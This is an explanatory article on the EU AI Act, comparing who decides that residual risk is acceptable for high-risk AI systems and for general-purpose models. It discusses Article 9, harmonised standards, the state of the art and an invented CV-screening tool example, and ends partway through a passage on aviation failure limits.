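# Who decides that an AI risk is acceptable under the EU AI Act: high-risk systems and general-purpose models compared

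## Two sets of rules in the AI Act and what each one regulates

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies directly in all 27 member states. Like most safety law, it allows products that carry some risk. Somebody therefore has to decide, before an AI product reaches the market, that the risk remaining after all the safeguards is small enough to accept.

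The AI Act has two sets of rules for deciding whether an AI risk is acceptable. The first covers high-risk AI systems, which include software for sorting job applications and AI that assists in surgery. The second covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both leave the initial decision to the provider, the company or body that develops the system or model (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems will have technical standards and the general state of the art as reference points outside the company, whereas providers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, under which each company writes its own criteria.

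### A system with a purpose and a model without one

The high-risk rules start from a system's intended purpose, the use for which the provider designs and sells it. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among its examples. A provider of such software knows roughly who will use it and on whom. It also knows which failures to look for, such as a qualified applicant never getting an interview or applicants of one sex or age group being ranked lower, and can test for them on sample applications before selling the software.

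The provider of a general-purpose model knows much less about how it will be used than the provider of a high-risk system does. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different downstream systems, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, can summarise a contract, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry, and OpenAI does not choose which of these tasks a customer uses it for. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter point out that AI of this kind is hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories, because the categories are based on purpose.

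The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. One product can therefore fall under both sets of rules. If a recruitment company builds its CV-sorting tool on GPT-4, the company has the duties of a high-risk provider and OpenAI has those of a model provider. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the law professors Kaminski and Selbst, adds that the model provider's duties stay the same whatever others build with the model.

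### How the second set of rules came in

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 with specialised AI in mind. Kutterer (2024) recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications. Under the proposal, companies that supplied ready-trained models only had to cooperate with the firms that built systems from them. This could work for a model trained to do one thing, such as classifying images, because the firm building the system could get the information it needed from the supplier.

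Governments were arguing about general-purpose AI before most people had heard of it. In the Council, where national ministers negotiate, the Slovenian presidency of 2021 excluded it from the text, and the French presidency of 2022 put it back under its own title. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI and left the details for later. Kutterer notes that under this position a provider could avoid regulation by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of use. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT six days before the Council's position, and by January 2023 the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

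The European Parliament was slower and so had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 would have regulated the models themselves, requiring developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to involve independent experts in doing so. Several governments, including France and Germany, opposed this position that autumn, and the negotiators did not reach a compromise until 8 December 2023, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to Gstrein and colleagues. Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model and have a copyright policy. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms,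 has a similar two-level structure, with extra duties for the very largest platforms.

Scholars disagree on how far the late rules on general-purpose models departed from the original plan. For Kutterer, they still fit the Act's risk-based approach and only add a kind of risk that is not confined to a single use. Kaminski and Selbst emphasize the departure, describing the Act as a product safety law with a core on high-risk systems, to which lawmakers later added a separate block on general-purpose models and assorted provisions that answer particular critics, such as the EU's data protection regulators. The block on models borrows concepts from the core but not its central requirement, a formal check before sale. Supervision also moves from national authorities to the AI Office, a part of the Commission.

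Both accounts can be right, because they concern different things. The legislators carried over to models the idea that a company must manage risk, but not the procedure that product safety law uses to test the company's judgement before the product is sold. The omission matters more to the question of who decides what is acceptable.

### Risk, systemic risk and the entrance to each class

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance both count. The definition does not specify how to combine the two or how much risk is too much. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that it suits every harm the Act covers. An engineer can estimate how often a brake will fail and how badly people will be hurt, but violations of fundamental rights can seldom be measured this way. Under EU law, the test is normally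 whether someone has violated a right, not how much harm followed.

Article 3(65) separately defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to everything built on it.

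Kutterer, writing about the December 2023 text, called this chain of definitions tautological and gave GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI's published list of that model's risks ranged from false statements and bias to weapons proliferation, and most of them had already appeared in smaller models. Under a strict reading, a risk that smaller models share is not specific to the most advanced models, even if an advanced model makes it much worse. A looser reading would include a risk that advanced capabilities have greatly increased, but providers could still argue over how large the increase must be.

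Whether a product falls into either class at all depends on simpler tests. Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk class:

- **Through a regulated product.** The AI system is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo assessment by an outside body. Medical devices, lifts and toys are among the products concerned.
- **Through a listed use.** Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

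The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, narrowed the first route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery is now covered separately by its own safety law. Under the second route, a listed system does not count as high-risk if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system, but no authority examines the reasoning beforehand. Listed systems that profile individuals always count as high-risk.

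For models, Article 51 relies on computing power. It presumes that a model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations) has high-impact capabilities and therefore belongs to the class with systemic risk. The negotiators had considered thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26. The choice affected how many models the presumption covers. Kaminski and Selbst cite a May 2025 count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found about 20 models above 10^25 and one above 10^26. A provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold. It will probably need to change it, since smaller models with more and better training data can outperform larger ones, and a fixed threshold therefore misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

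None of these tests measures risk as Article 3(2) defines it. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, observes that a system's class depends mainly on whether its purpose appears on a list drawn up in advance, and hardly on the probability and severity of harm in context. Training compute is a similar stand-in for risk. The provider weighs probability against severity, but only once a product is in the class.

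### How EU product safety law works

The high-risk rules follow a four-step template called the New Legislative Framework, which the EU also uses for toys, lifts and medical devices.

1. The legislature writes essential requirements in general terms. A high-risk AI system must, for example, reach "an appropriate level of accuracy".
2. Standards organisations fill in the detail. For AI the Commission has given the task to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that operate under EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal carries the reference of such a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.
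3. Before sale, the product undergoes a conformity assessment, a check that it and the provider's procedures meet the requirements. Depending on the product, the provider does this itself or hires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. The product then carries the CE mark and can circulate throughout the EU.
4. After sale, market surveillance authorities police the product. They can demand documents and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

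The template is based on the assumption that the manufacturer knows its product best. The provider of CV-sorting software may carry out the conformity assessment alone and doesn't need approval from any authority. By contrast, a public authority assesses a drug before anyone may sell it.

Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards inside. The fines and recall powers are hard law, but the meaning of "appropriate" accuracy for a given system depends largely on standards that private committees write. Until those standards exist, a provider has to work out the meaning alone.

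### Residual risk and four questions about it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has applied its safeguards. Suppose the maker of a CV-sorting tool has corrected its training data and arranged for a recruiter to review every rejection. The residual risk is that the tool will still turn away some people who should have had an interview. An acceptance criterion is the rule someone uses to decide whether a residual risk is low enough to go ahead. For the CV tool, it might be a maximum rate of wrong rejections, with a limit on how far the rate may differ between men and women. For a general-purpose model, it might be that the model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon. Both criteria are invented examples and do not appear in the Act.

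The AI Act needs a rule for deciding when a risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, and the Code of Practice has model providers define acceptable systemic risk for themselves. Kaminski and Selbst suggest that a law built on reducing risk assumes people will adopt the technology and that some remaining harm, even to fundamental rights, is tolerable. If so, much of the law's substance depends on where someone sets the limit of acceptable risk.

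Four questions bring out how the two sets of rules draw it:

- Who sets the acceptance criterion?
- Who applies it to a particular system or model?
- Who checks the result?
- Who answers for it if the decision was wrong?

These questions need separate answers because the same company can hold several of these roles at once. Any company that applies a limit can misjudge its product, but a company that also sets the limit can move it. When a company sets its own limit, an outside checker may test only whether the company kept to it, or also whether the limit was adequate. Only the second kind of check catches a limit that was too lax from the start. The last question is what consequences follow, such as a fine, a recall or a claim for damages, and who bears them.

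### The timetable as it stands

The two sets of rules originally followed the same general schedule but no longer do. The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to fine those providers started a year later, on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The high-risk duties, at least for the uses listed in Annex III, were due to start the same day, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the general date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms.

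| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are, or are safety components of, regulated products |

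The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for delaying the high-risk rules: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. Product safety law relies on external standards, so its rules are hard to apply before those standards exist. The rules for general-purpose models did not have to wait for such standards, because the Code of Practice was ready weeks before the duties began and let providers write their own criteria. As of December 2026, the model rules are in force, while the high-risk rules are still a year or more away.

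Even then, the high-risk duties will not apply to every system in use. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt on the same condition. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

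## When the remaining risk of a high-risk system counts as acceptable

Article 9 of the AI Act governs the decision to accept a high-risk system's residual risk. It requires the provider to set up a risk management system, a set of documented procedures for finding, measuring and reducing risks, and to keep it running for the whole life of the AI system. Most of the text, as it stood on 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, covers the steps leading up to the decision, and only a few words cover the standard for making it.

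### The steps before the decision

The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use it as intended. Article 9 does not specify how hard the provider must look. Schuett, who analysed a draft of the provision in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggests counting a risk as known if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for example from a public database of AI incidents. For harms that have not happened yet, Schuett proposes that the worse the possible harm, the more effort the provider should make to foresee it. Under that rule, a provider could hardly ever excuse itself by calling a catastrophe unforeseeable.

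Next the provider estimates and evaluates the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse includes carelessness, as when a recruiter who is supposed to check a CV tool's rejections starts approving them unread after a few busy weeks. Once the system is on the market, the provider must also evaluate risks that show up in the data it collects from actual use. The process then repeats. Schuett regards two rounds as the minimum, one during development and one before the system goes into use.

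The provider must first try to reduce the risks through the system's design. Where design cannot eliminate a risk, the provider adds controls as appropriate, such as human review. It also gives customers the information they need to use the system properly and, where appropriate, trains them. The Act is loosely worded on misuse. Article 9(2)(d) directs these measures only at risks from the intended use, but Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce every risk it has identified and evaluated, so risks from misuse count as well.

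The provider must test the system before selling it, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For a tool that screens CVs, this could mean a maximum rate of wrong rejections. The provider chooses the threshold, but must do so before testing. If it chose after seeing the results, it could always pick a threshold that its system passes.

The provider then judges whether the remaining risk from each hazard and the residual risk of the system as a whole are acceptable. If either is too high, the provider needs to take further measures and assess the risk again. Schuett concludes that if no measure brings the risk down to an acceptable level, the provider has to stop the project.

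### Who judges, and which risks count

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgement, and it sets no figure or scale for acceptable risk. Schuett notes that Article 9 also opens in the passive voice, saying that a risk management system "shall be established", but that Article 16 places this duty on the provider. The provider therefore makes the first judgement on a high-risk system, as it does on a general-purpose model.

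The European Parliament's 2023 amendments would have required providers to involve "experts and external stakeholders" when relevant, but the final text leaves this out. Official guidance on judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable has also been slow to arrive. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on providers' duties is to follow.

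Schuett fills the gap with a definition from the international safety literature, in which acceptable risk is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". If that is right, a provider cannot simply apply its own appetite for risk. The definition is sensible but hard to use, because a software company has no obvious way to find out how many wrongly rejected job applicants society would accept. Schuett concedes that providers "are left to their own devices".

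Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the development or design of the system, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Council added this limit, evidently to exclude risks that providers can do little about. For example, the maker of a CV tool cannot do much about an employer who writes a discriminatory job advertisement, or about a shortage of jobs.

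Read literally, the limit means that even a grave risk would fall outside Article 9 if neither design nor information could reduce it at all, and the provider would never have to judge whether it was acceptable. This should be rare in practice, because a clear warning reduces most risks at least a little, and Article 9 still covers risks that the provider can partly reduce. The limit also excludes fewer risks than it might seem to for a company that builds on somebody else's model. Such a company may be unable to retrain the model, but it can change the model's inputs, check its outputs, or choose a different model.

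### An invented example

Suppose a small company builds a CV-screening tool on a general-purpose model that it licenses from another firm. All figures here are invented. The tool's customers receive 100,000 applications a year, 20,000 of them from qualified people, half of whom are women. Before testing, the company decides that the tool may wrongly reject at most 9 per cent of qualified applicants of either sex, and that these error rates may differ between men and women by at most 3 percentage points. The company then runs the tool on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women whom experienced recruiters consider qualified.

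In the first results, the model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their careers, and more women than men have such gaps. The company cannot retrain the model, so it removes names and employment dates from each CV before the model scores it. It also has a recruiter review every application that falls just short of the cut-off.

| Stage | Qualified men wrongly rejected | Qualified women wrongly rejected | Difference | Wrong rejections a year |
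|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 10% | 18% | 8 points | 2,800 |
| After the design change | 8% | 12% | 4 points | 2,000 |
| After the design change and recruiter review | 6% | 8% | 2 points | 1,400 |

The last row meets both limits, but only if recruiters do their reviews. If they skip half of them, the rate for women rises back to about 10 per cent. Skipping reviews is foreseeable misuse, so the company changes the software to hold each rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, although a recruiter can still open an application without reading it. In a trial with customers, recruiters now do nearly all the reviews, and the rates stay at 6 and 8 per cent.

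The only other measure the company knows of is to add a second model that rereads every rejected CV. This would lower the rates to 5 and 6 per cent and prevent 300 more wrong rejections a year. It would cost €600,000 a year, or €2,000 for each wrong rejection prevented. Whether the company has to add the second model depends on how one reads Article 9.

### Why "as far as possible" did not survive

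Under the Commission's original proposal, the answer would probably have been yes. The proposal told providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, without mentioning cost. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that no provider could work with such a rule, because there is always one more measure to take. The CV company, for example, could add a third model after the second.

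Their main evidence comes from medical devices. The EU's device law uses the same phrase, but under its definition a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The AI proposal borrowed the phrase and left out the definition. The Commission had also read the phrase strictly in the past. In 2010 it objected to a risk management standard for medical devices because the standard let manufacturers consider cost. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account in Europe.

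According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the industry group for notified bodies then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep analysing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document. These reactions came from people in the certification business and do not show whether devices became more or less safe. They do suggest that the strict rule did not achieve its aim, since companies went on weighing costs and only stopped showing the analysis to the people who checked them.

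The negotiators adopted part of the remedy. The final Article 9(5) replaces "as far as possible" with the Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible". Providers must now look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks and take "appropriate and targeted" measures, as the Parliament had also proposed. The Commission's proposal covered "any" residual risk, but the final text covers the "relevant" residual risk of each hazard, which may allow a provider to disregard trivial risks.

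The final article omits two of the Parliament's other changes. One would have required that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and the other would have required providers to weigh their measures against the system's potential benefits. As a result, the words "cost" and "benefit" do not appear in Article 9, and lawyers disagree about whether the article implies these ideas.

### Three readings of how much is enough

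Read literally, "as far as technically feasible" makes cost irrelevant. The second model exists and works, so the CV company has to add it. This reading leaves little room for manipulation, but it brings back most of the trouble with "as far as possible", because a third model would be technically feasible too. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the new phrase mainly because the Commission had no record of interpreting it literally. They thought it workable only when read with the other references to reasonableness in the Parliament's version, some of which have since been removed.

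Feasibility also cannot be the only test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it only determines how much the provider must do to reduce that risk. If the best CV tool that anyone could build still wrongly rejected 30 per cent of qualified women, its provider would have done everything feasible and the risk could still be unacceptable.

Under the safety engineering principle of **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP), the provider must take every measure except those whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure is therefore still mandatory if its burden only somewhat outweighs its benefit. Some practitioners require a larger disproportion when the danger is greater, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI because of its small chance of very large harms.

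In *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2025) reads the Act's final text as containing the ALARP principle. In this reading, prohibited practices correspond to risks that are never allowed and minimal-risk systems to risks that need no attention. High-risk systems fall between the two, and their risks are tolerable only once the provider has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Teichmann adds that if a system's remaining bias amounts to systematic discrimination, the residual risk is probably unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce, because it conflicts with a fundamental right.

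Whether the CV company must use the second model then depends on how much a lost interview is worth. If the company puts it at €1,500, a cost of €2,000 is not grossly disproportionate and the second model is mandatory. At €100, the company could probably refuse. Under Teichmann's limit, it also matters whether a remaining gap of 2 percentage points between men and women is unlawful discrimination. If it is, the company cannot use cost to justify the tool.

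The legislators could have written "reasonably practicable" and did not, which weakens this reading. Teichmann treats "as far as possible", which still appears elsewhere in the Act, as another way of expressing ALARP, but the Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices. Article 9(3) supports the reading better. If Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can *reasonably* reduce, it arguably does not cover the part of a risk that the provider could remove only at absurd expense.

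Under the **proportionate to benefit** approach, the provider compares the remaining risk with the system's benefits. Schuett reads the draft to mean that a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it, provided that the company has also taken all the required measures. Medical devices again show the appeal of this approach. A surgeon's electrical cutting tool would be safer at low power but would no longer cut, so device law does not require the manufacturer to reduce the power.

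Suppose that recruiters working without the CV tool wrongly reject 9 per cent of qualified men and 12 per cent of qualified women. The tool is then an improvement for both groups, and its provider has a good argument for accepting the remaining risk. If recruiters alone wrongly reject only 4 per cent of each group, the tool's main benefit is that it saves employers time, and it is much harder to argue that this benefit is proportionate to the interviews that qualified people lose.

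Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, disputes that the Act permits this kind of weighing. Ebers, whose paper had the support of a technology industry association, thinks regulators *should* compare risks with benefits, including what society loses when it uses too little AI, and criticises the Act for not requiring this. The objection is a problem for the reading that the Act permits such weighing, because it comes from someone who wants the benefits to count. The fate of the Parliament's amendment on benefits is also a problem for that reading.

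Article 9(5) requires the provider both to reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. A large benefit may help make the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not excuse the provider from making a cheap design change. And a provider that has reduced the risk as far as it reasonably can has not shown that the rest is acceptable. No reading fits both requirements perfectly, but ALARP with a separate limit on the outcome, which is roughly Teichmann's position, comes closest. The courts have not yet had to choose between the readings, since the duties for recruitment tools begin only in December 2027.

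### What the provider writes down

Article 9 requires the provider to document its risk management, though it does not prescribe a form for the final judgement. Teichmann infers from the word "judged" that the provider must be able to give reasons. For the CV tool, the entry might read:

> The hazard is that the tool rejects qualified applicants, and rejects women more often than men. With all risk measures in place, it wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified men and 8 per cent of qualified women. The limits set before testing were 9 per cent for each group and a gap of 3 percentage points between them. A second model would prevent about 300 more wrong rejections a year for €600,000. The company has decided against the second model because it considers the cost grossly disproportionate. Recruiters working without the tool wrongly reject 9 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women. The company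 judges the remaining risk acceptable and will repeat the test every six months on data from customers.

An outsider could dispute almost every sentence of the entry. It does not explain why the limit is 9 per cent rather than 5, or what value the company puts on an interview. But it does contain specific claims that an outsider can dispute, unlike a bare statement that the risk is acceptable.

The company needs another entry for the overall residual risk. Suppose the tool also wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified applicants with foreign degrees, because the model has less information about foreign universities. That rate is also within the limit, but a woman with a foreign degree faces both hazards, and the rate for such women might be 15 per cent. Article 9 gives no method for combining hazards, so the company has to notice this group and decide what to do about it.

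### How the formula can change the answer

The company's figures depend on choices it made before calculating them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that each part of the Act's definition of risk (probability, severity and how the two combine) can be interpreted in several ways, and that a provider can get a different result by changing the interpretation.

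Probability depends on which event one counts. The CV tool wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified women, but only 1.4 per cent of all applications end in a wrong rejection, because most applicants are not qualified. Over a year, the probability that the tool wrongly rejects at least one person is practically 100 per cent.

Whether the risk counts as acceptable also depends on how the provider treats uncertainty. The company found 80 wrong rejections among 1,000 women, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 6.3 and 9.7 per cent. The company meets its own limit of 9 per cent if it uses the middle of that range, but not if it takes the more cautious approach of using the upper end. Gasiola and colleagues point out a worse temptation, to collect little data, which arises when a provider assigns zero probability to harms it has never observed. Had the company tested only ten qualified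 women, it would have had a 43 per cent chance of seeing no wrong rejections.

Severity is even harder to measure, because harms to rights have no common unit. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes do, as when an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity where nobody can price them. The CV company could use a ranking to establish that a lost interview is worse than a late reply, but not to decide whether preventing a lost interview is worth €2,000.

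The largest differences arise when the provider combines the two. The usual formula is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. Suppose the company scores a wrong rejection at 10 points of severity. The tool might also reveal an applicant's disability to an employer, which the company scores at 500 points but expects in 0.1 per cent of cases. The expected risk is 0.8 for wrong rejections (0.08 × 10) and 0.5 for disclosure (0.001 × 500). If the company accepts only risks below 0.6, it has to reduce the risk of wrong rejections further but may leave the risk of disclosure as it is.

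Under a severity-first method, the company would instead begin with every harm above, say, 100 points and consider probability only afterwards, so disclosure would get its full attention. Under a probability-first method with a cut-off of 1 per cent, the company would drop disclosure before assessing how severe it was.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies assessing the severity of harm before its probability, since it bans some practices because they gravely interfere with rights, without first requiring an assessment of how often harm occurs. They base this mainly on the rules for classifying systems. Article 9 does not prescribe an order, so a provider can still defend using expected risk, which combines severity and probability.

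Gasiola and colleagues call the danger "risk hacking", by which they mean that providers pick whichever interpretation makes their system look safest. They mainly worry that companies will do this to avoid the high-risk class altogether, but they see the same room for choice in risk management under Article 9. The duty to fix metrics and thresholds before testing stops a company from changing the formula once the results are in, but not from choosing a convenient formula at the start. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates of probability under several interpretations. The CV company would then have to record 9.7 per cent next to its 8 per cent, and anyone reading the file could see that the tool passed only because the company had used the middle of the range.

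## What standards and the state of the art add to the provider's judgement

The CV company in the invented example chose its own limit of 9 per cent and its own way of calculating whether the tool met it. Harmonised standards and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" could narrow these choices. The state of the art is roughly what competent people in the field already do, whether or not a standard includes it.

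### How a harmonised standard comes about

The process starts with a formal request from the European Commission to one or more of the recognised European standards organisations. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, and issued an amended request in 2025. The two organisations had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts write the drafts.

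In the enquiry stage, national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany collect comments on a finished draft. They would normally then hold a formal vote on the text, but the AI standards were running late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, members can skip the vote if the enquiry has a positive result. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but the committee may not address a justified criticism until the second edition, while providers already rely on the first.

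The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference (its number and title) in the EU's Official Journal. Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### What the presumption of conformity protects

The presumption of conformity applies once the standard's reference is published. Article 40 limits the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, as the European Commission restated in its request. With a standard in place, the CV company can show that it followed the standard instead of having to build its own case that its procedures satisfy the Act, and an authority that disagrees has to explain why.

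A standard on record-keeping doesn't protect a provider whose system is inaccurate, and a provider that writes down a procedure but ignores it has not followed the standard. Using a standard is voluntary, and the provider remains fully responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) stress in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* If the CV tool rejected 20 per cent of qualified women in actual use, an authority could use that evidence to rebut the presumption.

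How far a standard limits the provider's judgement depends on whether it sets the acceptable level of risk itself. If a standard allowed at most 5 per cent wrong rejections, the CV company would have to meet that limit. If it only required providers to choose a limit and document it, the company could conform with its 9 per cent and a competitor with 15.

### The state of the art as a moving yardstick

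Article 8 requires high-risk systems to meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI. The Act does not define "state of the art". CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) uses a definition from an international guide, the "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. According to a note, this means generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research, which may still be experimental.

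Whether the CV company needs a second model to reread every rejected application, at €600,000 a year, depends partly on the state of the art. If the idea has appeared only in a few research papers, the company can treat it as experimental. If most serious vendors are using a second model three years later, the company has to explain why its own tool can do without one, even though the text of the Act hasn't changed. It will also struggle to call the cost grossly disproportionate when its competitors are paying it. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, so the company cannot rely indefinitely on a comparison it made at launch.

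The duty to take account of the state of the art comes from the Act itself, so it applies even where no standard exists, and it also matters when a standard gets old. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that standards are static and struggle to keep up with technological change. If researchers discovered in 2029 that a bias test recommended in a 2027 standard missed an important kind of discrimination, a provider using the old test would keep its presumption of conformity until the Commission withdrew the reference or an authority rebutted the presumption. A careful provider would still change its test, because the state of the art would have advanced.

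The state of the art is a much better guide to which measures a provider should take than to how much harm is acceptable. An outsider can find out which tests and safeguards other vendors use, and ask why a provider left one out. But if every CV tool on the market wrongly rejected 15 per cent of qualified applicants, that rate would be normal but not necessarily acceptable. A new kind of product may also have no established practice to compare it with. No authority publishes an official account of the state of the art for each use, so the provider is the first to judge that too.

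### The AI standards in December 2026

So far, the Official Journal has published the reference to just one of the main AI Act standards, the one on quality management. Draft European standards have the prefix "prEN", and finished ones have the prefix "EN".

| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Finished, with its reference published |
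| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, after public comment in 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In preparation |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first standard supporting the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the Commission's decision publishing the standard's reference took effect on 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a provider organises its work. The October 2025 draft, sampled in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has chapters on management's responsibilities, staff competence, design, suppliers, system changes and the reporting of serious incidents. A provider could do all of this well and still set a lax limit on its product's errors.

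The risk management draft, prEN 18228, deals more directly with the decision to accept a risk. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The quoted wording comes almost verbatim from ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, so the committee was following normal practice for general standards. For medical devices, other documents set limits for particular products, but most high-risk AI uses have no such documents yet.

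The draft would still change what the CV company has to do. It lists a policy for establishing the criteria among management's responsibilities, and sets out separate procedures for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Annexes deal with criteria for interferences with fundamental rights and with the objective evidence behind the criteria. The company would probably have to justify its 9 per cent limit with data such as the error rates of human recruiters. Outsiders could then challenge the limit more easily, and the company would find it harder to change the limit unnoticed, but the limit would not necessarily be lower.

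Nobody can yet rely on prEN 18228 for a presumption of conformity. The draft carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. The comment period closed on 9 July 2026 in Finland, according to the Finnish standards body SFS (2026), while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the German deadline. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives the committee some time to finish the standard.

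Even once the standard is finished, a provider might follow every step of it and still accept a risk that an authority considers far too high. The provider could then argue that the presumption of conformity covers all of Article 9, including the judgement that the risk is acceptable. But a standard without risk levels can probably support only a presumption about the procedure, because Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, not just assessed in an orderly way. Much may depend on how the committee words the annex that will list the requirements the standard is meant to cover.

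### What an external limit looks like

Aviation has numerical limits on failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the example of a safety-critical function such as flight control, which may fail with a probability of no more than 10^-9 (one in a billion) per hour of operation. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. The manufacturer has to show that its aircraft meets this limit and cannot relax it after a disappointing test.

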